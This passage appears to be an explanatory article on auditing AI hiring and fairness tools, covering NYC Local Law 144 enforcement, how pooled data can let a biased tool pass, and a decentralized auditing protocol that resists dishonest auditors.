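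Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, but outsiders can't tell employers that are ignoring it from those that have decided their tools are exempt.

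In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that city officials reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. It also reports that the city received only two complaints in two years, and that staff correctly directed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to make a complaint. Few applicants know that software rejected them, so a system that relies on complaints would miss most violations even if every call were directed correctly. The city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to Timko and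 Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Passing an audit without being fair

A company can pass an honest audit because the data were badly chosen. New York's rules let a vendor supply records pooled from several employers. Suppose one employer's tool selects 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, another's does the reverse, and each has the same number of applicants of each sex. The pooled rates are 50 per cent for both sexes, a ratio of 1.00, although each employer's own ratio is 0.67. The rules bar auditors who have worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the vendor or employer, but an independent auditor can still be given misleading data.

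An auditor can avoid relying on a company's records by sending test cases to its system, but a company that recognises the test cases can treat them more fairly than it treats real applicants. Realistic cases are harder to recognise, and the best ones are real job applications or patient records, which employers and hospitals cannot freely share. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that many organisations each test a language model on their own cases and exchange only four counts: how many cases they had from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive decision.

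A dishonest auditor can easily fake the counts. Suppose honest auditors find that a model flags 300 of 1,000 comments about one religion as toxic, and 500 of 1,000 about another. An auditor who secretly works for the company then reports 600 invented comments about the second religion, none of them flagged. The rate for that religion falls to 500 of 1,600, or 31 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about one. In a simulation by Biswas and colleagues, two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to make an unfair model pass. Discarding unusual reports is a poor defence, because it would also exclude honest reports, such as those from a hospital with unusual patients.

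Auditopus divides the audit into rounds and gives every auditor the same number of queries in each, so nobody can dominate the total with one huge report. It then compares each auditor's reports with their earlier ones and gives less weight to auditors whose reports shift. An honest auditor's figures stay fairly steady because they draw from the same cases throughout, while a dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting their figures to cancel out what the others find. In tests with two models and two datasets, no moderately or very unfair model passed, even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit were harder to judge, because a small change in the estimate can reverse the verdict.

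The design assumes that dishonest auditors do not coordinate, that someone has approved every participant, and that the company cannot tell test cases from ordinary use. An auditor that told the same lie in every round would also look consistent, and only the limit on queries would restrain it. The published tests measure only demographic parity. Checking equal opportunity would require every auditor to know the right answer for each of its cases, and employers rarely know this.
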